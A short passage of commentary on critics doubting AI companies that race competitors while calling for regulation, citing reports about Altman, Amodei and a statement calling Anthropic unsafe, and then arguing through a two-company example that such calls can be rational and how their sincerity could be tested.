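Many critics don't believe companies that race while asking someone to slow them down. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compares Altman's warning to a satirical headline. Karpf observes that Amodei, despite his concern, didn't delay Anthropic's stock market listing. In November the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its pause commitments.

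A company that races its competitors while asking for a binding rule isn't necessarily hypocritical. In the two-company example, A does best by dropping review if there is no rule, but it would be better off if a rule made both companies keep it. A company that only wanted credit for caution would say the same things, though. Its sincerity would show in how it responds to a specific bill that would cost it money, and in whether it lets evaluators publish evidence that embarrasses it.
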